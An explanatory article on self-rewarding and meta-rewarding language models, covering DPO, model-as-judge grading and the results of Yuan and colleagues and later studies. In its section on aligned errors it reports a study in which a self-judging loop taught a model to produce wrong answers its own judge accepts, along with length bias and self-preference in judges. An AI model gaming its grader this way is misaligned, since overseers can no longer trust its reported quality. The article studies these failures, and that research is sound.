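# Self-rewarding language models and meta-judging: can a model supply its own training judgments?

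## How language models learn from judgments

A self-rewarding language model grades its own answers and then learns from the grades. It does this in the last stage of building a chatbot, when developers train a model that already writes fluent text to give answers that people find useful. This training requires judgments about which answers are better. For years, these judgments came from people or from a second model that had learned to imitate people's choices. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the model being trained to make the judgments, and researchers have since argued about how much a model can improve this way.

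A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far, and writes by drawing one token after another. The model's probability for a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine these probabilities. Every method described below works by making some answers more probable and others less probable. The methods differ in where they get the information about which answers to make more probable.

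### Demonstrations, rankings and a frozen reward model

A language model trained only on internet text continues whatever text it is given, and the most likely continuation of a question may be another question. Developers usually address this first with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to a set of prompts and the model is trained to give those answers a higher probability. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned the model on roughly 13,000 prompts.

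Writing a good answer takes longer than recognising one, so the next step asks people only to compare. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. From such pairs, over some 33,000 prompts, the team trained a reward model. This is a language model whose final layer puts out a single number, a score, in place of next-token probabilities. Its training loss on one pair is

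−log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Behind the formula stands the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical assumption that the chance of a person picking one item over another depends only on the difference between their scores. A difference of 0 means a coin toss, and a difference of 2 means an 88% chance.

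The reward model then stays frozen while the actor (the model in its role of answering prompts) is trained. The actor writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the actor from becoming too different from its starting version, because the reward model's scores are reliable only for answers like those it was trained on.

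The contractors at OpenAI agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors who hadn't supplied training data about 70% of the time. The reward model is therefore an imperfect imitation of a noisy standard. It also learned from an earlier actor's answers. Developers can collect new rankings and retrain it, as Ouyang and colleagues did to some extent, but each update requires more human work.

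### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. Their method, DPO for short, trains the actor on preference pairs directly, and it became the workhorse of self-rewarding research. The loss on one pair is

−log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

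Here x is the prompt, y_w is the chosen answer (w for "winner") and y_l is the rejected one. π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to answer y, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a reference model assigns to it. The reference model is normally a frozen copy of the model from before this training began. The logarithm is natural, and β is a positive number that controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. Developers adjust the model's weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

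Take the prompt "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" The chosen answer recommends blotting and cold water, the rejected one hot water and scrubbing. Suppose the reference model gives the good answer a probability of 0.010 and the bad one 0.020. (Real answers have vastly smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter.) With β set to 1 for easy arithmetic:

| State of the model | π(chosen) | π(rejected) | Ratio to reference, chosen | Ratio to reference, rejected | σ(…) | Loss |
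|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.010 | 0.020 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Chosen up, rejected down | 0.020 | 0.005 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| Both down, rejected further | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.12 |

At the start, the model equals its reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Doubling the good answer's probability and quartering the bad one's lowers the loss to 0.12. In the last row, the loss is just as low even though the good answer has become less likely than it was at the start, because the bad answer's probability has fallen further. DPO raises the good answer's probability relative to the bad one's, but the formula doesn't guarantee that the good answer becomes more likely than before.

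The loss also depends on β. Yuan and colleagues used 0.1, at which the shift in the middle row would lower the loss only to 0.59, so the model has to move much further from the reference before the loss flattens out. Each pair influences training less as the model gets it right. In the example, the pair's weight falls from 0.50 to 0.11. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

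The terms inside the loss have a second use. Go back to the reinforcement-learning goal: maximise the average reward, minus β times a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference. For any reward r, the model that does this best is

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

In words, multiply each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then divide by Z(x), the sum over all possible answers, so that the total comes to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

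r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is far too expensive to compute in practice. But the Bradley–Terry assumption uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, Z(x) is the same for both, and it cancels. What remains is the expression inside σ in the DPO loss. So the quantity

β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

behaves as a reward, even though nobody trained a reward model. This is the implicit reward: a score for how much more probable an answer is under the trained model than under the reference. In the middle row of the table the good answer scores 0.69 and the bad one −1.39. Since the Z(x) term has dropped out, these scores can rank answers to one prompt but cannot compare answers across prompts.

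### Asking a model for a verdict

A more obvious way to get a grade from a language model is to ask for one. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) studied this practice systematically in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. The judge (a model that scores or compares answers) receives a prompt containing the question, the answer or answers, and grading instructions. It may compare two answers, score a single one, or grade against a reference solution in the prompt.

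Yuan and colleagues' judge prompt is typical of single-answer scoring. An answer can earn up to five points, added one at a time, the first for relevance and the last for being an expert answer without padding. The judge writes a justification of up to 100 words and then a line with the total, which a script extracts. If the actor has written several answers to a prompt, the highest- and lowest-scored become the chosen and rejected answers in a preference pair for DPO.

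In Zheng and colleagues' tests, GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. But the models also failed in ways that bear directly on self-judgment. When the researchers swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in only 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. In a small test on mathematics, GPT-4 was misled into accepting a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials, including for a problem it could solve when asked separately. The failures dropped to 3 of 20 when the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem independently first and then put that solution into the judge prompt as a reference. Those models are long obsolete, but the remedy needed no information from outside the judge.

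A judge's verdicts can also contradict one another. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *LLMs-as-Judges*, that a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4, then fail to pick the first in a direct comparison. It may also rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

### From human labels to machine labels

Once models could judge passably, developers could replace human labels with the models' verdicts. The best-known early case is Anthropic's, described in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wrote 16 short principles about harmlessness. For each comparison, they gave a separate "feedback model" two answers and one randomly drawn principle, and asked which answer was less harmful, (A) or (B). They used the probabilities the model assigned to "(A)" and "(B)" as the label. They then trained a preference model on about 183,000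 of these comparisons and some 135,000 human comparisons on helpfulness, and used it as the reward for reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant as less harmful than assistants trained on human labels for harm. When trained too long against this reward, it also began adding reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its replies to hostile prompts. The grader in Constitutional AI was separate from the actor and did not change as the actor learned. Its verdicts therefore count as an outside signal, meaning information about answer quality that does not come from the model being trained. Self-rewarding methods go further and use the same model as actor and judge.

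Cost is one motive for that step. Bai and colleagues say that human-feedback training usually needs tens of thousands of labels, and Yuan and colleagues cite over a million annotations for Meta's Llama 2. Expert work is even more expensive. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) mention a set of 500 expert-written multiple-choice questions that cost over $120,000 to produce.

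A deeper worry is that people cannot reliably grade work beyond their own ability. Yuan and colleagues argue that superhuman systems would need superhuman feedback, and that a reward model trained on human preferences may stop at human level. By 2026 this had become a practical concern. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) observes that models' chains of reasoning have grown longer and their tasks have more steps, and that graders may need a model's help to find errors once a task approaches expert difficulty. Answer keys and test suites ease the problem in mathematics and programming, but there is no answer key for a eulogy or a business plan.

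None of this proves that a model can grade itself. Bai and colleagues set two conditions for any machine supervision. The supervisor's ability must grow in proportion to the actor's, and the supervisor must stay true to the intended goals. A model that judges itself has the same blind spots as judge and as actor, even though it might seem to meet the first condition automatically. Yang and colleagues warn that the less feedback rests on independent evidence, the more open it is to correlated errors and exploitation.

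### Four kinds of self-reward

A self-reward is any training signal computed from the model itself. Four kinds account for most of the research.

For example, a self-rewarding model drafts two emails declining a wedding invitation. Acting as judge, it writes a verdict on each, with a grade out of five and a reason. It then trains on the pair, with the higher-graded email marked as the preferred response.

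After one run of DPO, a model can supply preference judgments through its implicit reward, without being prompted to judge. Suppose there are two answers to a request for packing tips for Norway in March. A script computes how much more probable each answer has become since before that run, and labels the one with the larger increase as preferred. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, built the preference pairs for further DPO runs this way.

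Confidence measures how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities are. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model may put nearly all its probability on "Canberra", or spread it over Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne. Concentrated probabilities get a higher reward, even when the favoured city is wrong. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists several formulas for confidence. One of them, self-certainty, measures how far the model's probabilities at each token are from a uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary, then averages the result over the answer.

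One method rewards a model's sampled answers when they match the majority vote. If the model answers "What is a 15% tip on 46 euros?" eight times and six of the answers are 6.90, those six receive a reward of 1 and the other two receive 0. The method needs final answers that a script can compare, and He and colleagues note that many general tasks have no such criterion for voting.

### How researchers score the results

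Papers on this topic often use three chat benchmarks, usually with a GPT-4 model as the grader. MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, has 80 multi-turn questions, and the grader scores answers out of ten. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions and measures how often the grader prefers a model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's. Arena-Hard, from Li and colleagues, also compares a model with a GPT-4 baseline, on 500 harder prompts taken from real users.

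Language models that grade answers tend to favor long ones. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) raised one model's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% by asking it for detailed answers instead of concise ones. To correct for this, they fitted a regression that separates the effect of length from the effects of the model and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length term to zero. The resulting length-controlled win rate for the same model ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

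### The question and four views of it

Researchers disagree about whether a model's own judgments can keep improving it beyond the limits of the outside signal. Yuan and colleagues hold that judging is a form of instruction following, so it improves along with answering. Advocates of meta-rewarding think the judge needs its own training, which the model can provide by also acting as a meta-judge and comparing its own verdicts. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) needs no judge because it treats the human-written reference answer as the chosen one in every pair. On the sharpening view, self-judgment shifts probability towards answers the model already scores highly, which brings out what it knows without adding to it.

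## Self-rewarding: the view that judging improves along with answering

Yuan and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, argue that a frozen reward model limits how far the actor can improve, because the actor gets better during training while the model that scores its answers stays the same. They propose using one model both to answer and to judge. Since they treat judging as a form of instruction following, they expect training the model to answer to make it a better judge too, and a better judge to pick better training pairs for the next round. They compare this with pretraining, in which training on one task often improves performance on another. A separate reward model does not benefit from the actor's training in this way.

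*What Is Missing* (2026), a paper on feedback that describes what an answer lacks, hypothesizes that a frozen judge may give steadier training even if it is the weaker judge. A judge that shares the actor's weights can get worse as well as better, and every change alters the standard the actor is learning to meet. Letting the judge change is therefore worthwhile only if it improves.

### From M0 to M3

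The experiment used four models. M0 is Llama 2 70B, Meta's base model, without any fine-tuning. M1 is M0 after supervised fine-tuning on seed data. M2 came from M1, and M3 from M2, each through one round of self-judging and DPO. The loop therefore ran twice, though Yuan and colleagues count three iterations because they include the seed training.

The seed data came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations with human-written answers and human rankings of those answers. To train the model to answer, the researchers used 3,200 prompts with their top-ranked answers. Open Assistant has no written verdicts or scores out of five, so the researchers had to create the examples of judging. They fine-tuned a copy of the base model on the 3,200 answers alone (the baseline in what follows) and had it write a justification and a score for each ranked answer. They then used the human rankings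 to filter these verdicts, keeping only those where the order of the scores agreed with the ranking. Many of the scores were 4, so they also removed some of the verdicts with that score. This left 1,630 verdicts for training and 541 for testing.

Each round after that has five steps:

1. A fixed chat model writes new prompts in the style of the seed prompts.
2. The current model writes four different answers to each prompt.
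3. The same model scores every answer three times, and a script averages the three scores.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest averages become the chosen and rejected answers in a preference pair. If the two averages are equal, the prompt drops out.
5. DPO trains the model on the pairs, and the result is the next model in the series.

The scores follow the additive five-point rubric. A reply earns one point each, in order, for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, dealing usefully with its basic elements, being clear and well organised in the manner of an AI assistant, and showing expert knowledge.

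Suppose the prompt is "Write a note asking my landlord to fix a dripping tap." The answers and scores here are invented:

| Answer | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A. A polite note that names the tap and suggests times for a visit | 4, 5, 5 | 4.67 |
| B. A polite note that just says something is leaking | 4, 4, 5 | 4.33 |
| C. General advice on dealing with landlords | 3, 2, 3 | 2.67 |
| D. Instructions for changing a washer | 2, 1, 2 | 1.67 |

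A becomes the chosen answer and D the rejected one, and the loop discards B and C. A and B would have tied for first on the first score alone, which is why the judge scores each answer several times. DPO then makes A more probable relative to D. It uses only the order of the two answers, so this three-point gap has the same effect as a gap of a third of a point. The pair also contains no verdict, so the model gets practice at writing to landlords but not at grading notes.

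The first round yielded 3,964 such pairs and the second 6,942. The rejected answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers dropped them and fine-tuned only on 11,254 answers that scored a perfect five, the model won 29% of its comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%.

### Better answers, and longer ones

On the chat benchmarks, the answers improved with each round:

| Measure | Baseline | M1 | M2 | M3 |
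|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | – | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Mean answer length on AlpacaEval | – | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench, all questions | 6.85 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| MT-Bench, mathematics, code and reasoning | 3.93 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench, other categories | 8.60 | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 50.7% | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

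In January 2024, M3's win rate of 20.44% put it ahead of Claude 2 (17.19%) and one version of GPT-4 (15.76%) on the leaderboard. Those systems are now obsolete, but M3's lead over Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 70B (13.87%) is still interesting. Both started from the same base model, but Meta trained its version with over a million human annotations, while M3 used fewer than 5,000 seed examples.

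The researchers also compared their models' answers on 256 prompts. GPT-4 graded each pair of answers in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. M2 beat M1 in 55.5% of comparisons and lost 11.7%. M3 beat M2 in 47.7% and lost 12.5%. Against the baseline, M3 won 62.5% and lost 9.8%. M1 won 30.5% against the baseline and lost 30.9%, so learning to judge had neither helped nor harmed its answers.

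As a check on GPT-4, the researchers graded answers to 50 of the prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written which. Three of them judged each pair, and the majority decided. They also found that the advantage over the baseline grew from round to round. This is useful evidence because the graders were people, but the sample is small and the graders had designed the method.

The AlpacaEval figures are hard to interpret because M3's answers were on average 2.3 times as long as M1's, and the win rates are not corrected for length. Dubois and colleagues later found that another model's win rate differed by over 40 points between its concise and detailed answers. Length may also explain some of M3's gain, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. The later work on meta-rewarding added a length control to the training loop.

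The win rate on AlpacaEval's mathematics and logic prompts did not improve, and accuracy on GSM8K fell slightly in both rounds of self-training. Yuan and colleagues blame the seed prompts, which contain few reasoning tasks. They also conclude that their training mainly helps a model make better use of knowledge it already has. Advocates of the sharpening view say something similar about self-judgment in general.

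### How much the judge improved

Better answers alone would not show that the judge had improved, since a fixed judge can also train an actor. Yuan and colleagues therefore tested each model's verdicts against held-out human rankings from Open Assistant:

| Agreement with human rankings | Baseline | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers in the same order | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
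| Answers scored 5 that people ranked first | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| Whole ranking identical | 10.1% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 |
| Kendall rank correlation | 0.233 | 0.253 | 0.315 | 0.324 |

The only difference between the baseline and M1 is that M1 also learned from 1,630 human-filtered verdicts. Pairwise agreement rose by 16.6 points in total. The human-filtered verdicts account for 13.6 of those points, and the two rounds of self-training added 1.7 and 1.3. By this measure, which the researchers put first, more than four-fifths of the improvement came from human data.

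Measured by rank correlation, most of the improvement in judging came from self-training, though its contribution was small by another measure. Spearman's coefficient rose by 0.026 with the human-filtered verdicts and by 0.070 with self-training, and Kendall's shows a similar split. In the last round, however, the share of top-scored answers that people had ranked first fell from 44.3% to 43.2%. This matters because the loop takes its chosen answers from the top of the scale.

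These are small changes on a small test. If the 541 items are independent, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, which is at least as large as the gain in pairwise agreement from either round. Yuan and colleagues report no error bars and trained only one such series of models with the full seed data. All five measures were higher for M3 than for M1, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the measures come from the same verdicts and tend to move together.

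Nothing in the loop trained the judge directly. The preference pairs contain ordinary requests and answers, and a plot of the data shows the judging examples lying well apart from both. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model judged better because it had become better at following instructions in general. According to the survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), most frameworks of this type also focus on improving the answers rather than the judge. Adapting the judge directly has not produced dramatic gains either. In *J-Zero* (2026), a newer loop in which the judge adapts alongside the answering model, the judge's average accuracy on a standard test rose from 92.61% to 93.95%, with the largest gain, 3.70 points, on chat.

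Training on the human-filtered verdicts also helped the loop itself. Yuan and colleagues ran the loop again from the baseline, which had not been trained on any judging examples. That model often failed to give its score in the required format, and when it did, the score was usually 4. Since equal scores produce no pair, the two rounds yielded only 541 and 429 pairs from the same number of prompts. The answers still improved, but they lagged far behind those of M2 and M3, and the gap widened in the later round. Because the weaker judge also produced far fewer pairs for the actor to learn from, the comparison cannot separate the effect of verdict quality from that of the number of pairs.

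The 1,630 examples may have made so much difference because they mostly brought out an ability the model already had. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) found that base models can predict a judge's ratings of their own answers much better than chance, though noisily and with too much confidence. The paper concludes that pretraining develops most of what self-evaluation needs.

The wording of the judge prompt had a larger effect than all of the training. Yuan and colleagues first tried a rubric from earlier work, also with a five-point scale, in which the judge picks one of five described grades. With this prompt, the baseline put pairs in the human order 26.6% of the time, and its scores correlated negatively with the human rankings. With the additive rubric, the same model reached 65.1%. The researchers think that adding up points let the model break one difficult decision into several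 easier ones. People wrote both prompts and used human rankings to choose between them. Yang and colleagues observe that self-trained evaluators often depend on such outside help, including human-written prompts, a human-defined verdict format, or initial supervised training.

### Does skill at answering carry over to judging?

The method assumes that a model that gets better at answering also gets better at judging. Several later papers have tested this assumption, with results that at first seem to conflict.

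Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, ranked 15 models by the quality of their answers and then by how well their verdicts matched GPT-4o's. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.84 on AlpacaEval prompts and 0.97 on Arena-Hard. These figures exclude the comparisons, more than half of the total, in which GPT-4o's verdict changed when the answers swapped places. The correlation was much weaker when these comparisons were included. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, found the same pattern on tasks with known answers. Across 11 models, accuracy at solving problems and accuracy at judging solutions had correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming.

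These correlations compare different models, and a larger, better-trained model is likely to be better at most things, so they do not show that one model's judging improves when its answering does. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested, for each model, whether it was more likely to judge another model's answer to a question correctly when it could answer that question correctly itself. They controlled for whether the other model's answer was right, because the judges were lenient and on average marked 11 to 22 percentage points more answers correct than were correct. With that control, the correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of model and task, and above 0.5 in none.

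So good answerers tend to be good judges, but knowing the answer to a question helps surprisingly little with judging someone else's answer to it. This is compatible with the mechanism Yuan and colleagues propose, because they expect a general improvement in following instructions rather than a question-by-question one. But their mechanism has little direct evidence beyond their own table. Some evidence suggests transfer in the opposite direction. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) reports that training a model to judge also improved its general abilities, although M1's judging practice did not improve its answers.

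### Do the errors line up?

The loop also needs the model's judging errors to differ from its answering errors. Suppose a model has learned the false rule that every year divisible by four is a leap year. Asked whether 1900 was one, it answers yes in three of its four samples and no, correctly, in the other. As judge, it applies the same rule, so it gives the three wrong answers high scores and the right one a low score. DPO then makes the mistake more probable, and this happens every time the rule gives a wrong answer. If the judge's errors were random, most pairs would still favor the right answer, and training on thousands of them would still help.

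This requirement is in tension with the hope that judging skill follows from answering skill. The more judging and answering depend on the same knowledge, the more likely the judge is to fail on the questions where the actor fails. For example, to remedy weak correlation, Lin and colleagues had each judge compare the answer under review with the judge's own answer, and the correlation rose above 0.5 in 22 of the 33 combinations. But as they note, a judge that relies on its own answer will mark a correct answer wrong whenever its own is wrong.

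Chen, Wei and colleagues gave models a choice between their own wrong answer and another model's right one. Qwen2.5-72B, the best problem-solver in the group, preferred its own wrong answer in 86% of such cases in mathematics and 73% in factual knowledge. Weaker models tended to do this less. Most of a strong model's preference for its own work was still justified, because a strong model makes fewer mistakes. Writing out a long chain of reasoning before the verdict reduced the bias. In self-rewarding, both answers come from the same model, so a preference for its own work cannot decide between them, but the finding is relevant because it shows how hard it is for a model to recognise an error that it also produces.

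*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures the gain from checking a model's answers as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If a model solves 60% of problems, and 75% of the answers that pass the check are correct, the gain is 15 points. The study covered 37 models and nine benchmarks. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a check by a model of a different family. Stronger solvers were no better at improving their own work, and they accepted more of their own wrong answers. Recent reasoning models gained very little from self-checking, possibly because they already check themselves as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' outputs, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. A method that worked on Llama 2 may therefore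 help a current model less.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tests the assumption most directly. Zhou ran a self-judging loop with DPO on GSM8K and compared the model's verdicts with an answer key that the model never saw. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The inflation disappeared when Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval and changed nothing else, so the loop had taught the model to write wrong answers that the judge would accept.

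Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by using an answer format that left no room for reasoning. The gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so at 20% accuracy, up to 80 points of inflation are possible. The loop produced 74. When the model could reason step by step and started at 84% accuracy, the gap was only about 9 points. The danger is greatest on tasks that a model usually fails, which are also the ones people most want it to improve on. Zhou's results concern answers that are either right or wrong, and it is less clear what a shared blind spot would look like in a letter to a landlord.

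### One setting, two rounds of self-training

Yuan and colleagues describe their results as preliminary. They ran three iterations in a single setting and did not evaluate safety or study whether the model could learn to exploit its own judge. They also write that the improvement "likely saturates in realistic scenarios".

Other groups have since run similar loops on smaller models, with mixed results. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) repeated the method with Mistral-7B and found only limited gains from written verdicts. The same model's implicit reward gave better results, and a separate reward model did better than either. In their work on implicit rewards, Chen and colleagues also trained a Llama 3 8B model on its own written verdicts for three rounds. Its length-controlled win rate was 20.3% after the first round, 21.8% after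 the second and 16.9% after the third. They used the same prompts in every round, which may have contributed to the drop.

*Grad2Reward* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on open-ended questions in medicine and science. The model did almost as well when trained on its own verdicts as when trained on verdicts from judges of up to 30 billion parameters. This supports the claim that a model can judge its own answers adequately, but it doesn't show whether the model's judging improves.

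### Judging one step at a time

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, attribute the weakness in mathematics to giving a long solution a single score. Such a score does not show the actor which line went wrong, and models are bad at assigning it. In their test, GPT-4o's agreement with human verdicts was 0.32 when it scored whole solutions and 0.88 when it compared two candidates for the next step of a solution.

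Their loop therefore builds each solution one step at a time. The model writes six candidates for the next step, and then, as judge, compares them in pairs. Each candidate gets a point for every comparison it wins. The candidate with the most points becomes the next step of the solution and forms a preference pair with the candidate that has the fewest. If all six tie, the loop goes back a step and tries again. DPO then works as before, except that it compares the probabilities of two steps, given the problem and the solution so far, rather than those of two complete answers.

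Suppose the problem is to solve 3(x + 2) = 21. One candidate first step divides both sides by 3, and another incorrectly expands the bracket to 3x + 2. A judge given only finished solutions has to find that error among all the later steps. When judging step by step, it compares the two first steps directly, and training on this pair teaches the model to avoid that specific mistake.

The researchers used two versions of Qwen2.5-Math, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, and ran three rounds after the seed training. For comparison, they ran the original method, with a score for the whole solution, on the same models. The table shows the average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks:

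| Model and method | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, whole solutions | 51.9% | 50.2% | 51.1% | 53.1% |
| 7B, single steps | 51.3% | 53.8% | 54.2% | 55.7% |
| 72B, whole solutions | 57.1% | 58.7% | 58.5% | 55.8% |
| 72B, single steps | 55.9% | 59.4% | 59.3% | 60.6% |

Step-by-step judging raised the average by 4.4 points for the smaller model and 4.7 for the larger one. Judging whole solutions raised the smaller model's average by 1.2 points and lowered the larger one's by 1.3.

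The difference is less certain than the averages make it look. Two of the six benchmarks are small sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 with 30 and AMC 2023 with 40, but each counts as much as a larger set. The 72B model gained 10 points on AIME and 12.5 on AMC, and the eight extra problems it solved account for about four-fifths of its average gain. On the other four benchmarks, it improved by 0.8 to 2.3 points. The original method's loss at this size also comes largely from three competition problems. The evidence from the 7B model is firmer, because its accuracy on the much larger MATH benchmark rose from 69.5% to 73.3%, compared with a rise of 1.2 points with whole solutions.

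The method also starts with far more outside help than Yuan and colleagues used. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, divided 28,889 worked solutions into steps. For the judging examples, the researchers trained a 72B model on PRM800K, a set of human labels for individual steps of mathematical solutions, and used it to find pairs of good and bad steps. Then o1 compared the steps in each pair and explained its choice. The researchers kept a verdict only if it agreed with the 72B model and stayed the same when they swapped the order of the steps. This left 4,679 examples, and they set aside 500 of those for testing.

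On those 500 pairs, the untrained 7B model was right 57.2% of the time, and the 72B model 73.4%. After seed training, the figures were 92.8% and 95.6%. After three rounds of self-training, they were 92.2% and 95.6%. Zhang and colleagues see a slight dip and then a recovery as the models get better at mathematics, but the scores changed by no more than six test items from round to round. The models' answers improved over the three rounds, but the test showed no improvement in their judging after seed training. A small gain could have gone undetected, because the scores were already so high that the test left little room for improvement.

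## Meta-rewarding: the view that the judge needs training of its own

Yuan and colleagues trained the actor and expected the judge to improve as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), four of whose eight authors had worked on the original method, argues that this is why self-rewarding soon stops working. According to the paper, if the judge doesn't improve, the actor quickly learns all it can from the judge's scores. Further training then has no benefit, or it pushes the actor towards answers that the judge overrates.

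Later work supports part of this reasoning. *J-Zero* points out that a strong model rarely writes an obviously bad answer, so as training goes on the judge has to distinguish between answers that are closer in quality. *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning* makes a similar argument about creative writing, dialogue and ethical reasoning, where a judge that cannot recognise a good answer cannot give a useful training signal.

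Wu and colleagues train the judge by giving the same model a third role, as meta-judge. In this role, it compares two of its own verdicts on one answer and decides which is more accurate. The better and worse verdicts become a preference pair for training the model with DPO. This trains the model's judging directly, which the original loop did not do, and requires no new human labels. The researchers first published the method in July 2024 and tested it on Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions.

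### From eleven verdicts to one preference pair

Before the loop starts, the researchers fine-tune the model on the human-filtered judging examples from the original experiment. They then run four rounds, each with 5,000 prompts from a pool of 20,000 that a Llama 2 chat model wrote.

For each prompt, the model writes seven answers. Acting as judge, it then writes eleven verdicts on each answer, using the same five-point rubric as before. A script averages the scores. Each round produces 35,000 answers and about 385,000 verdicts. The original method used three verdicts per answer. Wu and colleagues chose eleven because, in early tests, more verdicts did not bring the scores closer to human judgments.

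The average scores determine which pairs of answers train the actor. To get training pairs for the judge, a script picks the answer to each prompt whose eleven scores vary most, on the assumption that the judge is least certain about it. The meta-judge receives the prompt, that answer, the rubric and two of the verdicts. It explains its reasoning, then picks the verdict that applies the rubric better. Eleven verdicts make 55 pairs, and the model compares each pair in both orders, so a single answer can require 110 comparisons.

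The swap is there because the order can sway the result, and the researchers also weight each win by its position:

ω₁ = wins in second position / all wins

ω₂ = wins in first position / all wins

If the verdict shown first wins 60% of the time, a win from first position counts 0.4 and a win from second position counts 0.6. These weights go into a "battle matrix", a table with one entry for every ordered pair of verdicts:

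B(m, n) = ω₁ · [m beats n when m comes first] + ω₂ · [m beats n when m comes second]

Each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The last step turns the matrix into one number per verdict, an Elo score like those of chess players. The scores ε are the ones that maximise

Σ B(m, n) · log σ(ε_m − ε_n)

over all pairs. This is the Bradley–Terry assumption again, with verdicts in place of answers.

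Suppose the answer under review explains to a child why the sky is blue, and take only three of its verdicts. Verdict P gives 4 points and notes that the answer never explains the word "scattering". Verdict Q gives 2 because the answer cites no sources. Verdict R gives 5, with general praise. The meta-judge prefers P to Q in both orders, but in the other two pairings it just picks the verdict it reads first. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the matrix looks like this:

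| Pair | Outcome | Entry for the first verdict named | Entry for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | P wins both times | 1.0 | 0 |
| P and R | Whichever comes first wins | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Q and R | Whichever comes first wins | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The best-fitting scores are 0.84 for P, 0 for R and −0.84 for Q. P becomes the chosen verdict and Q the rejected one. DPO then makes the model more likely to write P, relative to Q, when it judges that answer.

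The example also shows that, with the corrections for position, a strong position bias doesn't tilt the ranking but does leave fewer informative comparisons. When the meta-judge chooses by position alone, both verdicts receive the same entry, so the pair of comparisons favors neither. Unless one of the two comparisons ends in a tie or an unreadable reply, the weights only change how strongly the pair pulls the two scores together.

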